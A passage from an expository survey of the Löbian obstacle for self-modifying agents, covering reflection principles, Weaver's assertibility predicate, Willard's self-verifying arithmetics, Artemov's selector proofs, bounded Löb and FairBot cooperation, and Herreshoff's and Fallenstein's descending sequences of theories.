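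Other problems are harder to avoid. Two agents at the same level can't rely on each other's unseen proofs, even if they are exact copies. If the agent that runs tomorrow counts as a successor of today's, an agent uses up a level every day by continuing to run. The levels also fall with each generation, although successors are meant to be more capable. A sequence of theories therefore fails Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement of indefinite tiling, even if it lasts longer than anyone needs.

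### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Nobody in the chain proves that the top theory is sound. The designer needs a reason to believe PA+1,000,000, and she may feel that her reasons for believing PA are enough. It would be strange to accept every axiom of PA and every step of every proof but doubt that the conclusions are true.

Philosophers call this idea the implicit commitment thesis. Walter Dean, who named it and then criticised it, stated it as the claim that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to further statements the axioms don't prove. If accepting T commits us to T+1, the same reasoning leads from T+1 to T+2, and so on.

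*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) argues for a version of the thesis restricted to theories that are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of T but doubts "if T proves φ, then φ". Her doubt requires a plausible scenario in which T proves φ and φ is false. At least one axiom of T would have to be false in that scenario, and she has already ruled that out. So she has no grounds for doubting the reflection statement either.

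This argument covers only local reflection, and Brauer doubts that it extends to theories we believe on weaker grounds. For such theories, the corresponding principle would imply that nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That is too strong, because Gottlob Frege had good reasons for the axioms he proposed as a foundation for arithmetic, yet Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Besides arithmetic, an agent's theory will usually include claims about hardware, drugs or people, which are rarely certain.

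In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) derive a commitment to uniform reflection from two principles that sound modest. Under the first, if every proof in one theory can easily be turned into a proof of the same sentence in another, the second theory carries all the commitments of the first. Under the second, if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all recognisably axioms of a theory, anyone who accepts the theory is committed to "for every x, φ(x)".

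The derivation starts from statements of the form "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)", for particular numbers p and n. T proves each of these, because if p codes such a proof, T proves φ(n), and if p doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. So we can add them all to T as axioms without gaining any theorems. By the principle about lists of axioms, anyone who accepts the enlarged list is committed to the general statement "for all p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)", which is uniform reflection. Since the enlarged theory proves nothing that T doesn't, the other principle implies that anyone who accepts T is committed to uniform reflection too.

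The derivation is elegant, but a sceptic can reasonably reject the principle about lists, because it goes from all the particular cases to the general statement. PA cannot prove its own consistency precisely because it cannot take that step.

### Objections to the thesis

Dean objects that some people have coherent reasons for accepting a theory and nothing stronger. One example is finitism, which avoids reasoning about infinite totalities. William Tait argued that finitist mathematics consists of exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. If finitists were committed to the soundness of this theory, they would have to accept more than their own view justifies. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's claim that PA captures everything we can see to be true just from our grasp of the whole numbers. On this view, seeing that PA is consistent also requires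 the concept of a proof in a formal system.

Brauer replies that Tait's finitist accepts each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but has no way of describing them all at once. Brauer's thesis applies only to people who accept a theory under a description they understand. In answer to Isaacson, he restricts the thesis to creatures that have the general concept of proof. Humans can acquire this concept, and a machine that reads its successor's code to find out which proofs the successor acts on must have something similar.

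Dean also points out that reflection implies strong forms of transfinite induction. For PA, uniform reflection gives induction up to ε₀, and it may seem implausible that anyone who believes in ordinary induction is already committed to that. Brauer doesn't find this implausible and regards the disagreement as a clash of intuitions.

Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza give another reply to Dean in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*. They separate a fixed core of commitment from a part that depends on a person's reasons for accepting the theory. The core is a set of principles about truth, such as "a sentence is true exactly when its negation is not". For theories like PA, it proves no new arithmetical statements, so Dean's finitist can have commitments without leaving finitism. But the core would not help an agent facing the Löbian obstacle, because the agent needs a new arithmetical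 statement, such as the consistency of its successor's theory.

Dean's examples show at most that someone can coherently refuse to move from T to T+1. The designer is asking whether the move is justified, and she can have good reasons for it even if a finitist may decline. A more serious problem for her is that the move can turn a theory with one false axiom into a contradictory one. Halbach gives the example of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which becomes contradictory once we add the statement that it is consistent. An agent that started with this theory and always trusted its own axioms enough to move up a level could then prove anything, including that 3 and 5 are the right numbers for the registers.

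The agent cannot in general tell which theories are sound, so telling it to move up only from sound ones doesn't help. For this reason, Halbach insists that any condition on the thesis must be checkable by the person accepting the theory. He also describes an "overthinking objection", that a reasonable theory might commit us, after enough steps, to every sentence. If the thesis is right, we would need to check that the entire sequence of theories is consistent, not just the theory we started with.

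Philosophers also disagree about whether accepting reflection requires an argument. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) holds that someone who reflects on a theory she already accepts can gain a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. Halbach objects that proving a system sound takes real work, and that logicians have made bad mistakes even when writing down rules of inference. Requiring an argument seems the better policy for software, since one faulty rule could make every later approval worthless.

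If a designer programs an agent to keep adding reflection axioms by a fixed rule, all the axioms it will ever accept form another theory, and a program can list them. The agent cannot prove that this theory is sound, so any justification for the designer's trust in the procedure must come from outside it.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver tries to let a machine rely on its own theory without moving to a stronger one each time. He imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has proved a sentence φ. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine still has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out.

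Changing the machine's instructions so that a proof of "φ is provable" also permits the action solves the problem for the assistant, but Weaver gives two cases where it fails. The machine might prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or the action might require a proof of "for every n, φ(n)" when the machine has proved only "for every n, φ(n) is provable", as happens in PA with Goodstein sequences.

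His solution adds a new predicate to the language, which he reads as "is assertible". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not that justification is a proof in any particular formal system. Write Wφ for "φ is assertible". The main axioms are:

- φ → Wφ;
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ); and
- W(for every n, φ(n)) holds exactly when Wφ(n) holds for every n.

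Under a further axiom, all these axioms and those of the original theory are assertible. There is no axiom Wφ → φ. Weaver also doesn't assume that every sentence containing W is either true or false, because justifications might refer to one another in a circle.

He leaves out Wφ → φ because adding it would make the theory inconsistent. The argument uses a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the axiom φ → Wφ, but not assertible by its own definition. The theory therefore proves that L is false, and this alone causes no contradiction. But if the theory also contained WL → L, it could infer from the falsity of L that L is not assertible. This is equivalent to L, so the theory would prove both L and its negation.

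Weaver proves that the enlarged theory can show that each of its own theorems is assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one, so every line of every proof is assertible. The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because without the axiom Wφ → φ the theory can't then prove that it is consistent.

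The machine then follows what Weaver calls the box rule, which says that whenever φ permits an action, so does Wφ. If the assistant has proved φ, the machine can prove Wφ and may act. The rule also handles both of the harder cases. The machine can derive Wφ from "φ is true or φ is provable", because each alternative gives Wφ. It can also derive Wφ(n) for every n from "for every n, φ(n) is provable", and therefore W(for every n, φ(n)).

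The box rule has the machine *act* as if Wφ implied φ, although its logic doesn't allow that inference. Whether this is safe depends on the original theory. Weaver proves that if that theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that a false one is assertible. This can fail if the original theory is merely consistent. For example, starting from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the machine could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would then permit anything that 0 = 1 permits. The safety proof also relies on a definition of falsity for all arithmetical sentences, which PA's language cannot express. So the designer, though not the machine, still has to use a stronger theory to justify the rule.

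The rule lets a machine use another machine's proofs, but it doesn't let a parent machine hand over decisions to a successor that acts by itself. The parent can prove only that success is assertible if it switches the successor on, not that the successor will succeed. Suppose we relax the parent's standard to accept this, and give the successor the same relaxed standard. The parent can then prove only that it is assertible that success is assertible, and each further generation adds another "it is assertible that".

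Weaver constructs an endless series of agents in which each may switch on the next. Each agent tolerates one more layer than its successor, and the numbers of layers are constants whose values the theory never specifies. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, but they can fit any finite part of the series, so the theory remains consistent. He calls the construction nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard solution.

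His simpler suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite, much as Steinhardt proposed keeping the verifier fixed.

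## Self-verification in weaker systems and for weaker claims

A stronger theory lets an agent trust a weaker one. Logicians have also tried weakening the theory or the claim until a system can prove something like its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem leaves some room for this because it applies only to systems that contain enough arithmetic and satisfy the derivability conditions, and it is about one particular sentence, Con.

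The register puzzle is a useful test of the results. A cautious parent that reasons in PA leaves its successor switched off because it cannot prove that the successor will never find a proof that 3 and 5 are the right numbers. Self-verification helps the parent only if it lets the parent prove this.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

In 1993, Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, began publishing systems of arithmetic that verify their own consistency. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) explains how they work. Each has an axiom meaning roughly "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one". The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write, but adding it to PA gives a system that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Willard's systems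 can safely include the axiom because they leave out some of what PA has.

Unlike PA, Willard's systems don't prove that multiplication always has a result. They treat it only as a relation between three numbers, x × y = z. They can still prove that 3 × 5 = 15 and that if x × y = z, then y × x = z. In the systems discussed here, addition does always have a result.

Gödel's argument needs a number that codes a statement about that same number, so the number must have enough digits to hold its own definition. Starting from 2, twenty squarings give a number with over a million binary digits, which is plenty of room to describe the twenty squarings. Twenty doublings give a number with only 22 binary digits, too few to describe the doublings. This is the intuition behind Willard's proof that systems with addition alone cannot construct the self-referring numbers that Gödel's argument needs.

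Willard also restricts the rules of inference. Ordinary proofs use modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and "if φ, then ψ". This lets a mathematician prove a lemma once and then reuse it. Willard uses semantic tableaux, where a proof of ψ assumes that ψ is false and splits into cases until every case contains a contradiction. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary rules, but some of the proofs are vastly longer because they can't use lemmas this way. The consistency axiom covers only tableau proofs.

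This restriction is easy to undo by accident. One way is to let tableau proofs use "φ or not φ" as an axiom for every sentence φ, even though every such sentence was already a theorem. A proof can then split into the case where φ holds and the case where it doesn't, which brings lemmas back and makes many proofs much shorter. The consistency axiom now covers these shorter proofs too, and Willard shows that the system becomes inconsistent. With modus ponens, the second theorem applies even to systems that guarantee only that every number has a next one, as long as they prove the usual laws of addition and multiplication as relations. Willard credits this result mainly to Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay.

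Willard's systems keep a surprising amount of mathematics. Applied to PA, his method gives a system that proves every theorem of PA that has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. For example, it proves that there is a prime between n and 2n for every n above 1, because this statement involves no number larger than 2n. But it can't prove that every number has a square, or that long multiplication always produces an answer. Floating-point multiplication, where a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, is less of a problem. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that an idealised version of it can always have a result without causing a contradiction.

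A parent using one of these systems could make some progress with the register puzzle. The system proves that 3 × 5 is not 12. Under the consistency axiom in the version Willard published in 2005, a statement of this kind and its negation cannot both have tableau proofs, so the parent can conclude that no tableau proof shows 3 and 5 to be right. A parent using PA cannot do this. If the registers hold numbers of limited size, the parent can rule out the wrong pairs one at a time and approve a successor that acts only on tableau proofs in the same system. Ruling out all wrong pairs at once is harder, because the parent would have to prove that every wrong pair has a refutation, and the refutation's code number may be larger than any number the system can prove to exist.

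The parent's proof of consistency also gives it no independent reason for confidence, because the proof just cites an axiom that says the system is consistent. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's theorem that the system is consistent if PA's axioms are true. A designer who relies on this theorem to justify the axiom must already trust PA. Adding the axiom gives her machine a premise it can use, but no new evidence that the premise is true.

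### Consistency one proof at a time

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Sergei Artemov keeps PA intact and changes the statement to be proved. The usual consistency statement, Con, is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)", where C(x) means "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov instead treats consistency as the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. To prove the series in PA, he requires a method that takes any n and produces a PA proof of C(n), together with a PA proof that the method always works. He calls this pair a selector proof and traces the idea to Hilbert.

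One of his examples is a theory that starts from PA and combines an infinite series of levels, as T+ω does, except that each level adds only the statement that the previous one is consistent. Any proof in the combined theory belongs to some level, and the theory has an axiom stating that this level is consistent, so the proof does not end in 0 = 1. This reasoning covers every proof in the combined theory, although by Gödel's second theorem the theory cannot prove its own Con.

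PA has no such axioms, so Artemov's method for PA uses definitions of truth. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity it can define truth for sentences up to that level. Given a proof, the method chooses a truth definition that covers the most complex formula in it, then shows line by line that everything in the proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the proof doesn't contain it. Another proof may need a different truth definition, but PA can verify that the method works for every proof.

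One objection is that Artemov's proof is not what logicians mean by a proof of consistency. It establishes in PA that "for every x, PA proves C(x)", whereas Con is "for every x, C(x)". Deriving the second from the first requires uniform reflection, the same step that PA lacks for Goodstein's theorem. Willard calls Artemov's approach useful but "not a panacea", because it replaces the single theorem Hilbert wanted with an infinite collection of theorems.

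Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that Con is the wrong way to express consistency. If PA is consistent, Con is false only in models of PA with extra "numbers", one of which counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1 but corresponds to no actual proof. He concludes that Con requires more than consistency, so PA's inability to prove Con doesn't show that PA can't prove its own consistency.

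He is right that Con is stronger, in PA, than all the statements C(n) together. PA already proves each C(n), so adding them as axioms yields no new theorems, while adding Con does. But every general statement in PA, even a harmless one like "x + 0 = x for every x", also covers the extra numbers in nonstandard models. An agent that reasons in PA and needs a general premise has no other way to state it.

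Artemov himself discusses a more troubling case, a trick method that achieves the same formal result with almost no work. Given n, the method checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the calculation gives a proof of C(n). If it does, PA is inconsistent, and the method derives C(n) from the proof of 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify that this always works, but the method gives no reason to think PA is consistent.

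He excludes the trick by requiring the method to come from a genuine informal argument for consistency, one that would fail if PA were inconsistent. This takes human judgement, but he points out that the usual approach does too, since logicians have to reject artificial definitions of "proof" that let a system trivially establish its own consistency. This is a fair answer about what the statements mean, but it also implies that the formal result is weak evidence for consistency, since the trick achieves it as well. Any reassurance has to come from the informal argument, which uses induction for formulas of unlimited complexity, and someone who doubts PA is likely to doubt that kind of induction too.

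Selector proofs have limits, which make them more than wordplay. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA cannot give a selector proof for the consistency of PA plus Con. Con amounts to reflection for claims of Goldbach's form, so PA plus Con can infer such a claim once PA proves that every case has a proof. If PA had a selector proof for the consistency of PA plus Con, then PA plus Con would prove its own consistency. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, describes this as a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but finds infinitely many sound theories stronger than PA whose consistency PA can prove by selector proof.

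Artemov's result does not remove the Löbian obstacle, though he claims it removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. If the successor shows the parent a proof, Artemov's method proves that that proof does not end in a contradiction, but the parent could already check any proof it was shown. To switch the successor on, the parent needs the general statement that no number codes a proof that 3 and 5 are right. We could change the parent's rule so that "PA proves every case" is enough, much as Weaver's box rule does. For claims of Goldbach's form, the parent would then be acting as if it had assumed Con.

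### Ruling out short contradictions

A physical machine can only find proofs of limited length, so perhaps it only needs to trust those. Let Con(n) mean "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". PA can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string of at most n symbols. But with an alphabet of two symbols and n = 1,000, there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> strings of exactly 1,000 symbols, plus all the shorter ones.

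Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether much shorter proofs exist. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) describes his earlier proof that they do, for systems including PA and ZF. The length of the shortest proof of Con(n) is at most polynomial in n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If that power were 2, a proof for n = 1,000 would take around a million symbols. Pudlák's argument also uses limited definitions of truth. A proof of n symbols can't contain a formula longer than n symbols, so one truth definition covers every proof of that length.

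Friedman had shown that these proofs can't be extremely short either. Consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols". If it had such a proof in PA, PA could also prove that the proof exists, and so would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true, and any proof of it takes more than n symbols. But PA can derive the sentence from Con(n) by a fairly short argument, so a proof of Con(n) must have length at least n<sup>ε</sup> for some fixed ε above 0. For certain systems with finitely many axioms, later work showed that the shortest proof has length between a constant multiple of n/(log n)<sup>2</sup> and a constant multiple of n.

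This gives the parent a limited way to approve its successor. Suppose the successor may act only on proofs of up to a million symbols. The parent has a short proof that the pair 3 and 5 is wrong. If there were also a proof within the successor's limit that the pair is right, the two proofs together would give a contradiction of at most slightly more than a million symbols. The parent can rule this out by proving Con(n) for a suitable n, and it can do the same for other wrong pairs in registers of limited size.

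The parent may need a proof longer than the million symbols it allows its successor. If so, the successor can't use the same argument to approve a third agent with the same limit, because it isn't allowed to act on a proof that long. The limits would shrink with each generation, much as the levels do in a chain of theories.

The parent's task may also get harder if the successor uses a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then the lengths of the proofs in S that T has no short contradictions grow faster than any polynomial. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, an open problem about the limits of efficient computation. However, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs that a slightly stronger theory has no short contradictions. That theory is PA plus slow consistency, a weakened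 form of Con.

If the conjecture is right, bounded consistency also offers little reassurance to someone who doubts PA and trusts only a much weaker system. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that any proof she accepts would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. For example, a proof a billion symbols long might not rule out a contradiction a million symbols long.

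### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The parent's bounded approval works for one fixed limit at a time. A designer might prefer a single proof that covers every limit, so that she can give the agent more memory later without needing a new proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a version of Löb's theorem blocks such a proof.

Write □<sub>k</sub>φ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a claim that may depend on a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Critch's theorem is that if a system like PA proves

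for every k, □<sub>f(k)</sub> p(k) → p(k)

then it also proves p(k) for every k beyond some point, provided that f grows fast enough.

The growth condition depends on how many symbols the system needs to prove that a proof exists. Suppose that whenever a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, the system can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols. Then for every constant c, the limit f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c log k). The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log k digits, so applying a general theorem to a particular k takes at least that many symbols. Critch estimates that in theorem provers designed for easy checking, E(k) is at most a fixed multiple of k. In that case, f only has to grow faster than log k, and either √k or k is more than enough.

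His proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. It starts with a sentence L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). For large k, the combined length of the chained proofs stays within f(k), so the assumption applies and the system obtains a general proof of L(k) for all large k. Applying that proof to a particular k takes a multiple of log k symbols, which is less than g(k). This satisfies the condition inside L(k), so p(k) follows.

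Now let p(k) be the claim that 3 and 5 are the right numbers, whatever k is. If the parent could prove in general that every proof of this claim with at most k symbols is reliable, it would also prove the claim. A consistent parent therefore has no such general proof. Choosing a limit f that grows too slowly for the theorem to apply helps little, because if f grows more slowly than log k, proofs within the limit are eventually too short to mention k.

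This agrees with Pudlák's result. For each n, PA proves Con(n), the statement that no proof in PA of length n or less reaches a contradiction, and the proofs of Con(n) get longer as n grows. No single proof in PA covers every n, because it would give a proof of each Con(n) only about log n symbols longer than itself, which Friedman's lower bound rules out.

Critch was mainly interested in a case where the theorem helps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots play, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, so it seems likely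 that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either predicted this or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

FairBot and its copy cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication, □<sub>k</sub>p(k) → p(k), from the code, and Critch's theorem then gives p(k) for all large k. The implication is provable because FairBot makes p(k) true by acting on the proof, which no agent could do for a statement like 3 × 5 = 12.

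### Dropping assumptions about knowledge and belief

All these approaches equate an agent's beliefs with what it can prove. Philosophers and game theorists often use more abstract logics, with K for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines what happens to these logics when the agent can also think about sentences that refer to themselves, such as "I do not know this sentence".

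The standard logics of knowledge usually include these principles:

- **Necessitation.** The agent knows every theorem of the logic.
- **Distribution.** If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
- **Positive introspection.** If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
- **Truth.** If the agent knows φ, then φ.

The first three are the derivability conditions with "knows" in place of "proves". Once the language includes self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem applies to knowledge, and a logic that proves Kφ → φ also proves φ. The truth principle is Kφ → φ for every φ, so the logic proves everything. This happens to S4 and S5, two of the most widely used logics of knowledge. S5 is included because positive introspection follows from its other principles, among them negative introspection, the principle that an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't.

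Beliefs can be false, so KD45, the usual logic of belief, has no truth principle. It has instead the weaker principle that the agent never believes a contradiction, written B⊥ → ⊥. KD45 also has the other three principles for belief, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. This is the second incompleteness theorem applied to belief instead of proof. A logic by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief fails in the same way.

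Ahrenbach solves this by dropping both kinds of introspection. In his two systems, an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. He keeps the requirements that knowledge be true and beliefs be consistent, and assumes that an agent believes whatever it knows. In place of introspection, one system requires that an agent believe φ only if it does not *believe* that it doesn't know φ. The other has a weaker requirement, that an agent believe φ only if it does not *know* that it doesn't know φ.

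Even without introspection, the logic of knowledge becomes inconsistent if it includes self-referring sentences. Suppose a sentence L is equivalent to "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, because whatever is known is true, and so the agent would not know L. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know L. This is equivalent to L, so the logic also proves L. By necessitation, the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows L, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind, called the paradox of the knower, in 1960. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms, but the axioms he lists include no self-referring sentences. He insists that a realistic agent must be able to handle such sentences, and adding them makes both of his systems inconsistent.

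The argument doesn't work for belief, because believing L doesn't make L true. Suppose we keep only the principles about belief and add enough arithmetic to prove that 3 and 5 are wrong. By necessitation the agent believes they are wrong, and by consistency it doesn't believe they are right. It can therefore conclude that an exact copy, acting only on its beliefs, will never write 3 and 5.

The agent gets this by giving up positive introspection, and whether it can give that up depends on how it forms its beliefs. If its beliefs are the theorems of PA, positive introspection is the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ. PA proves this as a fact about arithmetic, so a designer can't remove it by choosing a different logic for the agent. That would take an agent that forms its beliefs in some other way, and Ahrenbach's axioms don't describe one.

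## Logical constructions that let an agent trust copies of itself

When agents pass control down a chain of reflection levels, the levels eventually run out. Suppose instead that the chain of theories has no bottom. Agent 0 uses theory T<sub>0</sub>, its successor uses T<sub>1</sub>, and so on without end. Each theory "trusts" the next, meaning that T<sub>n</sub> consists of PA plus the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

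for every x, if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ(x), then φ(x).

No agent is last, and no theory refers to its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not obviously apply.

The definition looks circular, because T<sub>0</sub> depends on T<sub>1</sub>, which depends on T<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. However, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent.

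To see why, let F be the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent", and let U be PA with F as an extra axiom. We can reason in U as follows:

1. Some theory T<sub>k</sub> is consistent. *The axiom F.*
2. T<sub>k</sub> proves that T<sub>k+1</sub> is consistent. *T<sub>k</sub> trusts T<sub>k+1</sub>, so it proves "if T<sub>k+1</sub> proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".*
3. T<sub>k</sub> proves F. *From line 2.*
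4. T<sub>k</sub> proves everything that U proves. *T<sub>k</sub> contains PA and proves F.*
5. U is consistent. *From lines 1 and 4.*

So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. That means PA proves that F is false, and so does T<sub>0</sub>, because it contains PA. But T<sub>0</sub> also proves that T<sub>1</sub> is consistent, which implies F. T<sub>0</sub> is therefore inconsistent, and the same argument applies to every other theory in the sequence.

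### Herreshoff's condition

Line 2 of that argument requires PA to prove, for all k at once, that T<sub>k</sub> trusts T<sub>k+1</sub>. Marcello Herreshoff found a way to block this general statement while keeping each particular case. In his version, T<sub>n</sub> has the axioms

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ(x), then φ(x).

For any particular n, PA can check whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no n does, so T<sub>n</sub> can drop the condition and trust T<sub>n+1</sub> completely. But line 2 is no longer available, because PA cannot prove that *no* number codes such a proof. That would amount to proving ZF consistent.

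The proof that these theories are consistent starts by assuming that ZF is inconsistent. There is then a smallest number that codes a ZF proof of a contradiction. If that number is 1,000, the condition fails for T<sub>1,000</sub>, so its extra axioms add nothing to PA. T<sub>999</sub> is PA plus one level of reflection, T<sub>998</sub> has two levels, and T<sub>0</sub> has a thousand. The same reasoning works in ZF for any number, and ZF proves that adding any finite number of reflection levels to PA gives a consistent theory. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T<sub>0</sub> is consistent", or equivalently "if T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

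Suppose T<sub>0</sub> were inconsistent. ZF could then prove that T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent, and from this prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, T<sub>0</sub> is too. The other theories are then also consistent. If T<sub>n+1</sub> were inconsistent, T<sub>n</sub> would prove both that T<sub>n+1</sub> is inconsistent and that it is consistent, which would make T<sub>n</sub> inconsistent as well. Repeating this step would make T<sub>0</sub> inconsistent.

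Every theory in the sequence proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. The proof adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" to each T<sub>n</sub>, giving a theory T<sub>n</sub>\*. In T<sub>n</sub>\*, Herreshoff's condition holds for every number, so T<sub>n</sub>\* trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>. If T<sub>n+1</sub>\* were inconsistent, T<sub>n+1</sub> would prove "ZF is inconsistent", and because T<sub>n</sub>\* trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>, this would contradict its new axiom. T<sub>n</sub>\* therefore proves that T<sub>n+1</sub>\* is consistent, and PA can verify this for all n at once. The original argument needs nothing more, so every T<sub>n</sub>\* is inconsistent. But adding "ZF is consistent" can make T<sub>n</sub> inconsistent only if T<sub>n</sub> already proves that ZF is inconsistent, so every T<sub>n</sub> must prove this.

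So every agent in the chain believes that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, while rejecting each number it checks. This violates Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that general beliefs fit particular ones. It could also lead an agent to make a bad decision. Suppose an agent must make sure that a valve gets closed, and can leave this to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and closes the valve when it finds one. The agent can prove that the program will close the valve, but if ZF is consistent, the program will search forever and the valve will stay open.

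### A sound sequence with narrower trust

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, removes the false belief by having each theory trust the next one less. The note describes work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Here T<sub>n</sub> adds only one axiom to PA:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent.

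Fallenstein uses ZF with the axiom of choice, but this doesn't affect the argument. The same proof shows that these theories are consistent if ZF is. They are therefore also sound, since the only thing T<sub>n</sub> adds to PA is a true statement about the consistency of T<sub>n+1</sub>.

T<sub>n</sub> trusts T<sub>n+1</sub> only about claims of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, that every number passes a mechanical test, because a consistent theory can't prove a false claim of this form. "ZF is inconsistent" instead claims that a certain number exists. T<sub>n</sub>\* would therefore no longer have to accept it just because T<sub>n+1</sub> proves it, and the derivation of the false belief fails.

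This narrower trust is enough for the register puzzle, where one can check any given pair by multiplying and adding. An agent using T<sub>n</sub> can prove the general statement that if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves a pair right, the pair is right. It can therefore switch on a successor that uses T<sub>n+1</sub>, which can in turn switch on one that uses T<sub>n+2</sub>. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world". If a computer could simulate the world, this goal would mean that at every time t, a finite calculation would show the world still intact.

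Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, extend the method to agents that compare plans by their total reward. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Plan A is then at least as good as plan B exactly when, for all numbers s and t, A's weighted reward over the first s steps, plus the most it could still earn, is at least B's weighted reward over the first t steps. If the rewards are computable fractions, a calculation can check this for each s and t, so the comparison also has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture.

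The theories in this sequence get weaker, because T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent and T<sub>n+1</sub> cannot prove this itself. But the loss is small. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and since ordinals can't decrease forever, this measure must stop falling after finitely many agents. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA.

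Getting much more trust from sound theories is hard. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from the known result that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. Fallenstein's theories are sound, and therefore 2-consistent, so they cannot all prove that their successors are 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh ask whether sequences too complicated for a program to list can avoid this limit, and find that the answer depends partly on how one presents the sequence.

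### Safe for an unknown number of steps

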